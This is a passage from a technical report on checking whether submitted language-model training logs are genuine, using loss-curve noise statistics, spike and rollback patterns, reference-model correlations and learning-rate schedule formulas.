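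### Testing the scatter against the declared settings

The crudest test is to multiply the observed scatter by $\sqrt{B}$ and check whether the result is a believable spread of per-sequence losses. For a run with the flagship's batch size and loss, a scatter of 0.05 would imply a spread of 3.2 nats, which is hard to believe when the mean is 0.89. A scatter of 0.001 would imply a spread of 0.064 nats, which would mean that the loss was almost the same on all kinds of text.

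An auditor can narrow the range by measuring the spread directly on a few thousand sequences of the declared data, using one checkpoint or a public model of similar quality. Auditors could practice on the checkpoints released with *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026), which come from runs with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters and batches of 16 to 1,024 sequences. The scatter from sampling should fall eightfold from the smallest batch size to the largest.

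The scatter also depends on how the code logged the loss. If it logged the loss from only one of 64 chips, each with an equal part of the batch, the scatter would be eight times what the formula predicts. If it logged ten-step averages, the scatter would be about a third of the prediction. Both practices are common enough that anyone who finds a mismatch should first ask about the logging code.

A change of batch size within a run gives a cleaner test, because the auditor does not need to know the per-sequence spread. OPEN-1B's late doubling would work, as would Mellum 2's increase from 2,048 to 4,096 sequences near the start. With 1,000 independent residuals on each side of the change, the auditor can measure each side's scatter to within about 2%, enough to detect the 29% drop expected from doubling the batch size. The main risk is that the developer changed the data mixture or the learning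 rate at about the same time.

The gradient norm should respond too. If $G$ is the true gradient and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples, the gradient measured on a batch satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,|G_{\text{batch}}|^2 = |G|^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}.$$

Doubling the batch halves the noise term in the squared norm and leaves the signal term unchanged, so the typical norm should stay the same or fall by up to 29%. If it fell from 0.129, the median in the OPEN-1B log, to 0.100, solving the two equations would show that noise contributed about four times as much as signal to the squared norm before the change.

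This ratio leads to what McCandlish and colleagues named the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/|G|^2$. It is the batch size at which noise and signal in the gradient are equal. In the example, it is about four times the original batch size. McCandlish and colleagues measured it on eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and video games, and found that it rises over a run as the loss falls. They also give a way to measure it with little extra computation while training on several chips, so a developer could easily log it. The noise scale is one more relation between columns that a forger may get wrong, although an auditor would want to see how it behaves in modern runs before relying on a 2018 result.

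The scatter should also change as the model learns. At the first step, the model gives every token nearly the same probability, so all sequences have about the same loss and batches hardly differ. The spread grows as the model learns easy text faster than hard text, then seems to narrow again later. Ajroldi and colleagues calculate the sampling error of their held-out loss as the per-sequence standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$, and they find that this error shrinks with larger models and more training data. A forger who adds noise of constant size to a smooth curve will reproduce neither change.

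The narrowing is hard to use on its own, however, because a change in the training data can outweigh it. When the K2-Horizon team changed the flagship's data mixture between phases, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10. A new mixture probably also changes how much the loss varies between sequences.

Passing all these tests is weak evidence that a curve is genuine, since a forger can look up the same formula. Nguyen and colleagues fabricated records with noise of a realistic size, and none of their statistical detectors did much better than guessing.

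### Noise with a memory

If the developer shuffled the data well, the noise from sampling batches is independent from step to step, so a hard batch does not make the next one hard. The noise from the random movement of the weights is correlated across steps, for reasons that are easiest to see in a model with a single weight.

Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, and let each gradient carry an independent error $\xi_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$. With learning rate $\eta$, the update is

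$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(h w_t + \xi_t) = (1-\eta h)\,w_t - \eta\,\xi_t.$$

Each step keeps a fraction $1-\eta h$ of the weight's displacement and adds a new random push. The correlation between displacements $k$ steps apart is $(1-\eta h)^k$, so if $\eta h = 0.001$, a displacement takes about 1,000 steps to fade to a third. When pushes and fading balance, the variance of $w$ is about $\eta\sigma^2/2h$, and the average extra loss is half the curvature times this:

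$$\frac{h}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2h} = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}.$$

A higher learning rate thus makes the weights fluctuate more. Since $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $1/B$, the extra loss depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe this ratio as an effective temperature and warn that the relation fails for very large batches.

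Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, derive the same result for many weights, and a version of it predicted the loss of small transformers well when the learning rate changed. In their experiments, dividing each curve by its own final loss cancelled much of the noise. This works only if fluctuations within a run are strongly correlated over time, so that a run with unusually high loss late in training already had unusually high loss somewhat earlier.

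We can test the residuals for memory by computing their autocorrelation, which is their correlation with the same series shifted by $k$ steps. If wandering makes up a share $q$ of the residual variance and sampling the rest, the simple model predicts an autocorrelation of $q(1-\eta h)^k$, which may start very low but should fade slowly. In a log of 210,000 steps, the standard error is about 0.002, so even a $q$ of 1% would be detectable. If a forger adds independent random numbers to a smooth curve, the autocorrelation is zero at every nonzero shift.

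The result depends on how the auditor removes the trend. Subtracting a 200-step running average also removes most fluctuations that last longer than 200 steps, so a genuine curve may look memoryless. The auditor should therefore apply the same procedure to genuine logs from similar runs.

Data order can produce a much stronger memory than the weights do. The temporary rise in the OPEN-1B loss, which the team attributed to the changing mix of text, was 0.10 when averaged over 2,000 steps. Each batch had 1,152 sequences, so if the per-sequence spread was like the flagship's, sampling noise in such an average would be about 0.0005, or roughly 200 times smaller than the rise.

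Mellum 2's loss curve has 16 faint dips in each phase of training, caused by duplicate sequences in the data. Its data software sorted sequences by a hash, a number computed from their contents, which put exact duplicates next to each other and at about the same place in every block of data. Each phase had 16 such blocks, so in the last phase, which lasted 49,306 steps, the loss dips roughly every 3,080 steps. The team found that the duplicates had no measurable effect on training and left them in. Without the data, an auditor might think a program had generated the regular dips, even though the curve is genuine. An auditor who had the data could predict where the dips should fall, and a forger who had not examined it would be unlikely to put them there.

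### The shape of the tails

The sampling noise in a batch of 4,096 sequences should be close to normal, because averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution. A single sequence that is 10 nats worse than average raises the batch loss by only 0.0024, a fifth of the flagship's usual fluctuation. The jump from 0.89 to 1.07 would have required about 370 sequences, each 2 nats harder than average, if the text alone caused it. Either that batch contained a large cluster of odd text or the weights had briefly moved to a point where the loss was higher.

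Real curves have large upward jumps. Normal noise would rise more than five standard deviations above the mean about once in 3.5 million steps, but the flagship's final trajectory has 83 separate episodes above that level in the 210,000 steps of phase 1. A forged curve with normal noise therefore has too few large upward jumps, even if its typical scatter is right.

It is less clear what the tails should look like between ordinary noise and outright spikes. Most research on this concerns gradients, and the results conflict. Some researchers found heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution, while others found nearly normal noise.

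Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, argue that the two camps measured different things. They held the weights of small image classifiers fixed, computed gradients on 5,000 batches, and ran formal tests on the gradients' distribution. In one untrained network, the gradients across all the weights followed a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, at 81.8% of steps. The researchers found no power laws in the same network when they tested each weight separately across steps, which isolates the noise caused by batch sampling. That noise passed a test for normality for 66.8% of the weights.

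A log records one quantity across steps, so the second result is the relevant one, and it favours light tails. But normal noise would pass that test about 95% of the time, and Xie and colleagues found pass rates well below that even with batches of 1,000. Their networks were also tiny, and because they held the weights fixed, they could not detect any heavy tails caused by the weights' movement.

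Huang and Deng call the question actively debated and list rival explanations for heavy tails, including noise whose size depends on the current weights and, in language models, the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare. An auditor therefore has no good theoretical basis for rejecting a curve because its tails are somewhat too light or too heavy. Comparing the curve with genuine logs from similar models would be safer.

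### Running a reference model on the same batches

If the developer declares the data order, the auditor can use a much stronger test, which is to run a reference model on the declared batches and correlate its residuals with those in the submitted log. Shared batches can produce similar noise in two honest logs, so here the auditor expects a correlation and becomes suspicious if it is missing.

Suppose that the two models' losses on individual sequences have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging over a batch of independent sequences shrinks the variances and the covariance by the same factor, so the correlation survives intact. Only the noise that does not come from the batch dilutes it. If sampling accounts for shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the two residual variances, and the rest of the noise is unrelated, the expected correlation is

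$$r = \rho\sqrt{q_1 q_2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and both shares at 0.8, $r$ is 0.72. Noise that a forger invented without looking at the batches would give an expected correlation of zero, with a standard error of about 0.03 over 1,000 steps. Even if a genuine curve gave a correlation of only 0.2, it would be easy to distinguish from the forgery.

The reference model can be small. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compares the losses of a 37-million-parameter model and a 760-million-parameter model on the same individual examples and reports a very strong correlation, though slightly weaker on some tasks. Running a 100-million-parameter model over 1,000 of the flagship's batches would take about $7 \times 10^{18}$ operations, roughly three millionths of the compute used to pre-train the flagship. It is uncertain whether the correlation holds across such a wide gap in size, but even a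 reference model of several billion parameters would take little compute compared with that pre-training.

No one appears to have published a measurement of the correlation between two models' step-to-step residuals on shared batches. The nearest evidence is in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, where Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model repeatedly and measured the average gap between loss curves. Changing only the starting weights gave a gap of 0.011, and changing only the data order gave 0.016. In 26 comparisons across various models, they kept both the same and changed the learning rate and the size of the weights together, keeping their ratio constant. The median gap was 0.0025. These results are consistent with data order leaving a recognisable mark on a curve. However, an average gap mixes short-term noise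 with lasting differences in level, so it cannot replace the correlation.

K2-Horizon's public logs would allow a direct measurement. Four of its models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with batches of 2,432 sequences, but in two different orders. The 3.7B and 36B models saw the same batches at every one of 1.1 million steps, and so did the 7B and 32B models. If the theory is right, the residuals should correlate strongly within each pair and hardly at all between models from different pairs. The comparison between pairs is a control, because it would reveal any correlation that comes from the shared recipe rather than the batches. The 36B model also has a different architecture from the other three, so comparing it with the 3.7B model would test whether the correlation holds across architectures. Until somebody measures the correlation in honest runs, an auditor can only guess where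 to set the threshold.

Invented noise would fail the test, and so would a genuine curve from a run with a different data order. If a forger cuts 5,000 steps out of a real log and renumbers the rest, the correlation disappears after the cut but returns when the auditor shifts one series by 5,000 steps. The auditor then knows where the cut is and how long it is. The forger could avoid detection only if the declared data order contained the same cut.

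The developer does not have to show the auditor every batch. If the reference model sees a random quarter of each batch, the correlation is about half as large, which is still well above zero. But even a quarter of the data may be more than a developer is willing to share. A developer can also declare the wrong batch order by mistake, for example when a data loader skips some batches after a restart. The auditor should therefore try shifting the declared order by a range of offsets before concluding that the correlation is missing.

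A forger with access to the declared data can defeat the test by running a small model on the real batches and using its residuals as the noise. This requires computation and the dataset, so the test still rules out forgeries made with only a formula and a random number generator.

The correlation also works better for ordinary fluctuations than for spikes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the OLMo 2 language models, traces many spikes to batches with long stretches of repeated text. The same stretch could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or in one data order but not after reshuffling. A spike that appears in the submitted log but not in the reference model's curve is therefore no evidence of forgery, and the auditor should leave spikes out of the correlation.

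## Loss spikes, restarts and rollbacks

In most large training runs, the loss occasionally jumps far above its usual noise. It often recovers within a few steps, but sometimes the developer has to restart from an earlier checkpoint. These events affect several columns of the log at once, so an auditor can check whether they are consistent.

### How Adam produces a spike

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, traced one kind of spike to Adam, the optimizer that trains most large language models (usually in a variant called AdamW). For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square:

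$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With smoothing parameter $\beta_2$, $v$ reaches back roughly $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps, which is 1,000 steps for $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and 20 steps for $\beta_2 = 0.95$.

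For a single weight with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, plain gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$ at each step, so once the curvature $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, every step overshoots by more than the last. Adam divides by $\sqrt{v}$, which makes the effective curvature $h/\sqrt{v}$. Adam also averages the gradient, which multiplies the effective curvature by $(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)$, or 1/19 at the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$. With $h = 1$, the weight should become unstable when $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ passes $2 \times 19 = 38$. Bai and colleagues ran Adam on this problem at many learning rates, and the loss spiked each time the ratio reached about 38.

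For a model with many weights, the curvatures form a matrix $H_t$, and the effective curvature is

$$\hat H_t = \frac{1}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\,\operatorname{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}\right) H_t.$$

Training becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, its curvature in the steepest direction, satisfies $\lambda_{\max}(\hat H_t) > 2/\eta$. The loss may keep falling for a while even then, because the model may be moving in other directions. It rises once the curvature along the gradient itself also passes the threshold:

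$$\lambda_{\text{grad}}(\hat H_t) = \frac{g_t^\top \hat H_t\, g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert^2} > \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

In a small network trained with Adam, $\lambda_{\max}$ crossed the threshold ten times, but the loss spiked only the seven times that $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ crossed it too.

Bai and colleagues divide a spike into five stages. The loss first falls normally. Then the gradients shrink, $v$ shrinks with them, and the effective curvature rises. When the curvature passes the threshold, the loss jumps. The gradients eventually grow large enough to pull $v$ back up, which brings the curvature below the threshold, and the loss falls again. The jump is large because $v$ lags behind the gradients. In a one-weight run with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the curvature crossed the threshold at step 782, but $v$ kept shrinking until step 845 even though the gradients were already growing.

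A smaller $\beta_2$ should shorten this delay, and it reduced spikes in the experiments. With $\beta_2 = 0.5$ (and a lower $\beta_1$), the one-weight problem had only small oscillations. A transformer with about 10 million parameters had seven spikes at $\beta_2 = 0.999$, and retraining it at 0.9 mitigated them. In a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens, spikes became less frequent each time the researchers lowered $\beta_2$.

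The proof covers only the one-weight case. Calculating these curvatures takes a lot of compute for models much larger than 200 million parameters, so an auditor of a frontier run cannot expect to find $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ in the log and has to look for its effects on the loss and the gradient norm.

### Other causes

Spikes also occur in runs with a low $\beta_2$. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of failure in the model's output layer in runs with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and deliberately high learning rates. This layer gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

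Short spikes came from a few tokens where the model gave a high probability to the wrong token. In one case, the text continued "Command" as "Commandery", but the model gave another ending a much higher probability, and the loss on that one token was 610 nats. Ignoring the worst 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes. If those tokens averaged 100 nats each, they would add 0.2 nats to the batch's average loss. Skipping the batches that triggered spikes only delayed the spikes, which suggests that the cause was in the weights or the optimizer's state as well as in the text.

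The other failure is a slow, permanent rise in the loss late in a long run. Adam makes all the logits drift in the same direction. This would be harmless with exact arithmetic, but bfloat16 values just above 1,024 are 8 apart, so rounding erases the differences between large logits. At the highest learning rate in this experiment, all five runs failed when the output layer used bfloat16, and none of five failed when it used float32. A late rise like this would be more believable if the developer had declared bfloat16 for that layer.

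Noisy data can also make a run diverge. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) mixed random tokens into clean text and trained each configuration with 20 seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No run on clean text diverged. A 540-million-parameter model diverged in none of its runs with 30% noise and in all 20 with 70%. Deeper models diverged more easily, and a 35-layer model did so in 15% of runs with only 5% noise.

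Between those extremes, the outcome depended on the seed. Of four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15% noise, two diverged, one spiked and recovered, and one trained smoothly. An auditor who knew every setting except the seed could not have predicted which curve the developer would submit.

Zhang and colleagues can often use the largest attention logit, a score that controls how strongly the model attends to an earlier token, to tell whether noisy data or an excessive learning rate caused training to diverge. At step 1,000, the maximum was between about 1,800 and 4,000 in settings where noisy data caused divergence, and above 4,000 where a high learning rate did. If a developer logged this quantity, the auditor could check it against the explanation given for a failed run. The thresholds apply to this training setup and would need recalibrating for another.

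Real corpora contain less extreme versions of this problem. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* traces two spikes at the very start of training to stretches of data with abnormally little variety, such as a single token repeated through a whole sequence.

### Spike counts in six models

To count spikes, an auditor needs a definition that works at any noise level. *K2-V2* (2025) introduced the one that its successor, *K2-Horizon*, uses. Let $y_t$ be the loss at step $t$ and $m_t$ its median over a trailing window of 1% of the run (this $m_t$ is unrelated to Adam's). The typical fluctuation is the median absolute deviation from that rolling median, and the score is

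$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t}, \qquad \text{MAD}_t = \operatorname{median}_{s \in W(t)} |y_s - m_s|.$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise is normal. A spike is any step with $z_t > 5$, and an episode lasts from the first such step until $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps.

Medians matter here because a spike would hardly change them but would distort a standard deviation. One step at 950 times the usual fluctuation would raise the standard deviation of a 1,000-step window about thirtyfold and hide most other spikes until that step left the window.

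The table gives the counts for all six models and lists the flagship's two phases separately. Discarded episodes are those on branches that the developers abandoned when they resumed from a checkpoint. A rollback rewinds the run by more than 250 steps, the usual distance between checkpoints.

| Run | Steps | Episodes kept | Episodes discarded | Share of all episodes in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
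| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

Most spikes in the flagship were short, but their heights varied widely. Half of the kept episodes in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer. The median episode peaked at a $z$ of about 17, or roughly 0.2 nats above the trend, and the largest reached a $z$ of about 950. Some discarded episodes were much longer. In one that began at step 84,114, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and had not fully recovered when the branch ended at step 84,547. The run resumed from step 82,001, so the event does not appear in the final trajectory.

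Spike timing differs between training recipes. If spikes were spread evenly, 40% would fall in the first 40% of a run. The vast majority fell in that period in *K2-V2*, as did 91% in the 0.9B model, but only 43% to 67% did in the runs that held the learning rate constant. The K2 team suspects that a falling learning rate suppresses late spikes.

The gradient norm gives little advance warning of a spike. In the flagship, a rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm over the preceding ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike in both phases (by factors of 1.9 and 1.8). Increases 11 to 100 steps beforehand had no measurable effect. The rise in the last ten steps may be the start of the spike.

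### Spikes that came back

The flagship's developers usually responded to a spike by resuming from the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases they rolled back further. So 69% of the spike episodes in phase 1 are not in the final trajectory.

Some spikes do not look random, as one stretch of training shows. Around step 199,555, the loss rose from its usual 0.9 or so to roughly 18. The developers resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 ten times. Six of those attempts reached step 199,538, and five of the six spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542. Rolling back to step 196,000 got the run past this point. Spikes then appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520, and the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through.

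Independent random spikes would almost never line up this way. Phase 1 had 267 spike episodes in 210,000 steps, so a spike would start within four steps of a given point only about 1% of the time. Once one attempt had spiked there, the chance that at least four of the other five would do the same would be less than one in ten million.

Each attempt probably started from the same weights and optimizer state and saw the same batches, so only rounding made them differ. Starting 3,500 steps earlier gave those differences more time to grow. This explanation also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that avoiding one spike often just delays the next.

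The jump to 18 is also higher than 12.4, the loss from guessing uniformly over this model's vocabulary. A model can do much worse than uniform guessing if it gives the correct tokens very low probability. A forger might treat 12.4 as a ceiling, and an auditor who did the same would wrongly reject a genuine curve.

### Checks on a submitted log

If a log contains dozens of spikes, the auditor can compare their durations and heights with those in genuine logs. A forger who adds isolated outliers of similar size will get both distributions wrong. In the flagship's first phase, the tallest kept spike was more than 50 times as tall as the median one. A single spike is much less informative, because genuine spikes can last anywhere from one step to hundreds.

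When the loss spikes, the gradient norm should usually change at about the same time. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) tested a related statistic, which compares the current squared gradients with Adam's running average of them. In the larger of two image models, 14 of 15 loss spikes came one to eight steps after this statistic spiked in the model's first layer. In the smaller model, 13 of 15 did, and a loss spike had a 1% probability of following this closely by chance. If a forger adds spikes to the loss column alone, the other columns won't show matching changes. Twenty such spikes would be suspicious, though a single one could be genuine.

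An auditor can use the optimizer settings to calculate how a gradient spike should affect later updates. Suppose a weight's gradient is ten times its usual size for one step. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, $v$ rises to $0.95 + 0.05 \times 100 = 5.95$ times its previous value, so Adam divides later updates by an extra factor of about 2.4. The excess in $v$ halves roughly every 14 steps. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the extra factor is only about 1.05, but it fades over hundreds of steps. An auditor can check for this pattern if the developer logged the size of the updates. Most large runs clip the gradient, which means scaling it down whenever its norm exceeds a limit, so the calculation has to use the clipped value. The flagship's log records the norm before clipping, which exceeded the limit of 1.0 on about 1.5% of steps in phase 1.

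Restarts allow more exact checks:

- A complete log should contain some step numbers more than once, because a resumed run repeats the steps since the checkpoint. Missing step numbers are harder to explain, since a rollback repeats steps and does not skip them.
- The run should resume where a checkpoint existed. The flagship saved one about every 250 steps, and the four resume points in the troubled stretch are all multiples of 250.
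- The first repeated steps should have nearly the same losses as the originals if the batches were the same, and the two branches should then drift apart. With exactly reproducible arithmetic, they should stay identical.
- Discarded steps take up chip time. If a developer blames rollbacks for a gap between the chip-hours used and the length of the final curve, the discarded branches should account for the difference.

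A declared restart rule can also be checked against the final loss curve. The flagship's monitor triggered a rollback when the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeded 1.2 at least once. A final curve that contained such a stretch while the rule was active would need an explanation. There could easily be an innocent explanation, because the thresholds depend on the usual loss level and engineers have to adjust them when it changes.

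A forger who starts from a genuine log can pass all of these checks more easily because the log's spikes are already consistent with its other columns.

### Why a clean curve is weak evidence

The absence of loss spikes is weak evidence of fabrication, because honest runs vary widely in how often they spike. The 36B model had 30 kept episodes in 1.1 million steps, and the 7B model had 403. Data cannot explain the whole range, because the 3.7B model had 225 episodes on the same batches as the 36B model, and the 32B model had 100 on the same batches as the 7B model. $\beta_2$ cannot explain it either, because it was 0.95 for all four models.

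Suppose a developer submits a curve of 20,000 steps without a spike. At the 36B model's rate, an honest run of that length would average 0.5 spike episodes, and if episodes were independent, 58% of such runs would have none. At the 7B model's rate, the average would be 7.3, and fewer than one run in 1,000 would have none. Whether the curve looks suspicious therefore depends on which honest model the auditor compares it with. Real spikes cluster, so long stretches without one are more common than this calculation implies.

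Some training recipes prevent almost all spikes. Chen and colleagues compared five pairs of runs that differed only in whether the normalization layers, which keep the model's internal values at a steady scale, had trainable scaling factors. Every run without these factors spiked, while every run with them trained smoothly. Zhang and colleagues eliminated all divergences, even with 70% noise, by normalizing the vectors used to calculate attention logits. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025) describes software that ignores updates from groups of chips whose results look anomalous, partly to prevent spikes. A developer who uses such methods could honestly submit a log with few or no spikes.

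The way developers record and publish curves removes more spikes. If a log keeps only every 100th step, a four-step spike has a 4% chance of appearing in it, and smoothing can flatten those that do appear. *K2-V2* builds its "clean" loss curve by joining the segments that led to the final model, leaving out the regions that restarts erased. This is a sensible way to show how a model came about, but it removes the repeated steps and the worst spikes, which an auditor would most want to examine.

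It would make sense to request the discarded branches before judging a clean curve. Developers may no longer have the checkpoints from those branches. The K2 team, for example, deleted most of its older checkpoints to save space, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. But the logged numbers take up very little space, and the team still had enough of them to count the spikes on its discarded branches.

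## Traces of the learning-rate schedule

The learning-rate schedule shapes the loss over thousands of steps. Several published formulas predict that shape well enough for an auditor to check whether a submitted curve fits the schedule the developer declared.

### Why a lower rate gives a lower loss

In the one-weight model of step-to-step noise, the weight's jitter adds $\eta\sigma^2/4$ to the loss, so cutting the learning rate to a tenth eventually removes nine-tenths of this excess. The cut also slows learning, so developers start with a high rate and lower it later.

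Most runs begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero over hundreds or thousands of steps. The loss falls steeply during this period anyway, so the warmup probably leaves little trace that an auditor could recognise.

Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate falls along half a cosine wave, often to a tenth of its peak. The lower rate reduces the loss gradually over most of the run, so the loss curve has no visible corner. The main alternative holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end. The loss then flattens out during the constant phase and bends sharply downwards when the decay starts.

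The final drop in loss can be large. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that generate text by gradually removing noise, and compares training runs with and without a final learning-rate decay. The decay lowered the final loss by about 2.45%.

### The multi-power law

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, give a formula for the whole curve. Counting steps from the end of warmup, the loss at step $t$ is

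$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,\bigl(S_1(t) + S_W\bigr)^{-\alpha} - \mathrm{LD}(t).$$

$S_1(t)$ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps up to $t$, and $S_W$ is the sum during warmup. The first two terms describe a run that never lowers its learning rate, in which the loss falls as a power law towards a floor $L_0$. The formula uses the summed learning rate instead of the step count because two small steps move the weights about as far as one step twice as large.

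The last term is the correction for decay:

$$\mathrm{LD}(t) = B\sum_{k=1}^{t} (\eta_{k-1} - \eta_k)\Bigl[1 - \bigl(1 + C\,\eta_k^{-\gamma}\,S_k(t)\bigr)^{-\beta}\Bigr].$$

Each cut in the learning rate, $\eta_{k-1} - \eta_k$, eventually lowers the loss by $B$ times the size of the cut. The bracketed term is the fraction of that reduction that has occurred by step $t$. It starts near 0 and approaches 1 as $S_k(t)$, the summed learning rate since the cut, grows. $C$ and $\gamma$ set how quickly it rises, and $\beta$ sets the shape of the rise.

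With the published values for a 400-million-parameter model, a sudden cut in the learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-5}$ produces half of its eventual reduction in loss within about 450 steps, but 90% takes about 4,800 steps. This delay can expose a forged curve in which the loss drops all at once when the rate is cut.

Luo and colleagues fitted the seven parameters separately for models with 25, 100 and 400 million parameters (not counting embeddings), using three runs each. One run kept the rate constant for 24,000 steps, one followed a cosine over the same length, and one lasted 16,000 steps and cut the rate to 30% of its peak partway through. They then predicted the loss for schedules that they had not used in the fit:

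- two 24,000-step runs with a constant phase and a final decay
- two runs with a sudden cut to 10% or 60% of the peak
- constant and cosine runs three times as long as those in the fit.

The mean absolute errors were 0.0039, 0.0038 and 0.0053 nats for the three sizes. The worst relative error for the largest model was 0.7%, or about 0.02 nats. The final losses of three 25-million-parameter runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 0.0007, so the error comes mostly from the formula rather than chance.

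Removing the correction term raised the mean error for the smallest model from 0.0039 to 0.0378. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) had proposed a formula with a simpler correction, in which the benefit of a learning-rate cut arrives exponentially. In Luo and colleagues' tests, that formula had a mean error of 0.0071 for the largest model, and its predicted curve bent the wrong way during a linear decay.

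### A noise model with one constant

Qiu and colleagues' noise model needs fewer fitted numbers but more measurements. It starts from a real run at a constant rate and predicts how the loss would differ under another schedule. If $\tau$ is the summed learning rate, $L$ and $\eta$ belong to the constant run, and primes mark the new schedule, then

$$L'(\tau) \approx L(\tau) + 0.21\,\bigl(\eta'(\tau) - \eta(\tau)\bigr)\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma'(\tau).$$

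Here $\eta$ is the learning rate as a fraction of its peak, and $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma'$ is the total variance of the gradient noise, adjusted for the way Adam rescales each weight's gradient. The formula compares the two runs at points where their summed learning rates are equal, so they have made about the same progress and differ mainly in how much they jitter.

Qiu and colleagues tested it on transformers with roughly 10 to 80 million parameters that predicted small images piece by piece. A single constant, 0.21, fitted several schedules, model sizes and training lengths, and it is close to the 1/4 that theory gives for a quadratic loss. The match is partly empirical, because they left out a second term in the derivation, for the change in the gradient noise itself. This term was usually 3 to 10 times smaller than the first, but including it made some predictions worse in another type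 of network, for reasons they could not explain.

Luo and colleagues also tried a correction proportional to the cut in the learning rate, but its mean error was about twice that of their full law. Qiu and colleagues think this correction did worse because it treats the gradient noise as constant. Qiu and colleagues' version would be harder for an auditor to use, because it requires a reference run at a constant learning rate and measurements of the gradient noise, which an ordinary loss log doesn't include.

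### Two schedules for the same model

Once its constants are fitted, the multi-power law predicts the loss curve from the learning-rate schedule alone. For the 400-million-parameter model, the published values are $L_0 = 2.52$, $A = 0.66$, $\alpha = 0.42$, $B = 614.3$, $C = 0.16$, $\beta = 0.88$ and $\gamma = 0.56$. Two example schedules each last 24,000 steps, including 2,160 of warmup, with a peak rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and a final rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. After warmup, one follows a cosine, while the other stays at the peak until step 20,000 and then falls linearly.

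Halfway through, at step 12,000, the summed learning rate for the constant phase, including warmup, is 3.276. The rate has not been cut yet, so the loss is $2.52 + 0.66 \times 3.276^{-0.42} = 2.921$. The cosine run has a summed rate of only 2.875, which gives a loss of 2.944 before the correction. But its rate has already fallen by 38%, and correcting for that lowers the loss by 0.058, to 2.885.

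| Step | Cosine | Constant, then decay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6,000 | 3.076 | 3.080 |
| 12,000 | 2.885 | 2.921 |
| 20,000 | 2.764 | 2.838 |
| 24,000 | 2.741 | 2.711 |

The cosine run is ahead for most of the way and loses at the end. If a forger submitted the cosine curve with a log that declared a constant rate until step 20,000, the loss would be 0.036 too low halfway through and 0.074 too low at step 20,000. It would then fall by only 0.02 during the decay, when it should fall by 0.13. The missing final drop is probably the best evidence, because it doesn't depend on the exact level of the curve. (Since the published parameters are rounded, the levels in the table could all be off by about 0.01, but the gaps would hardly change.)

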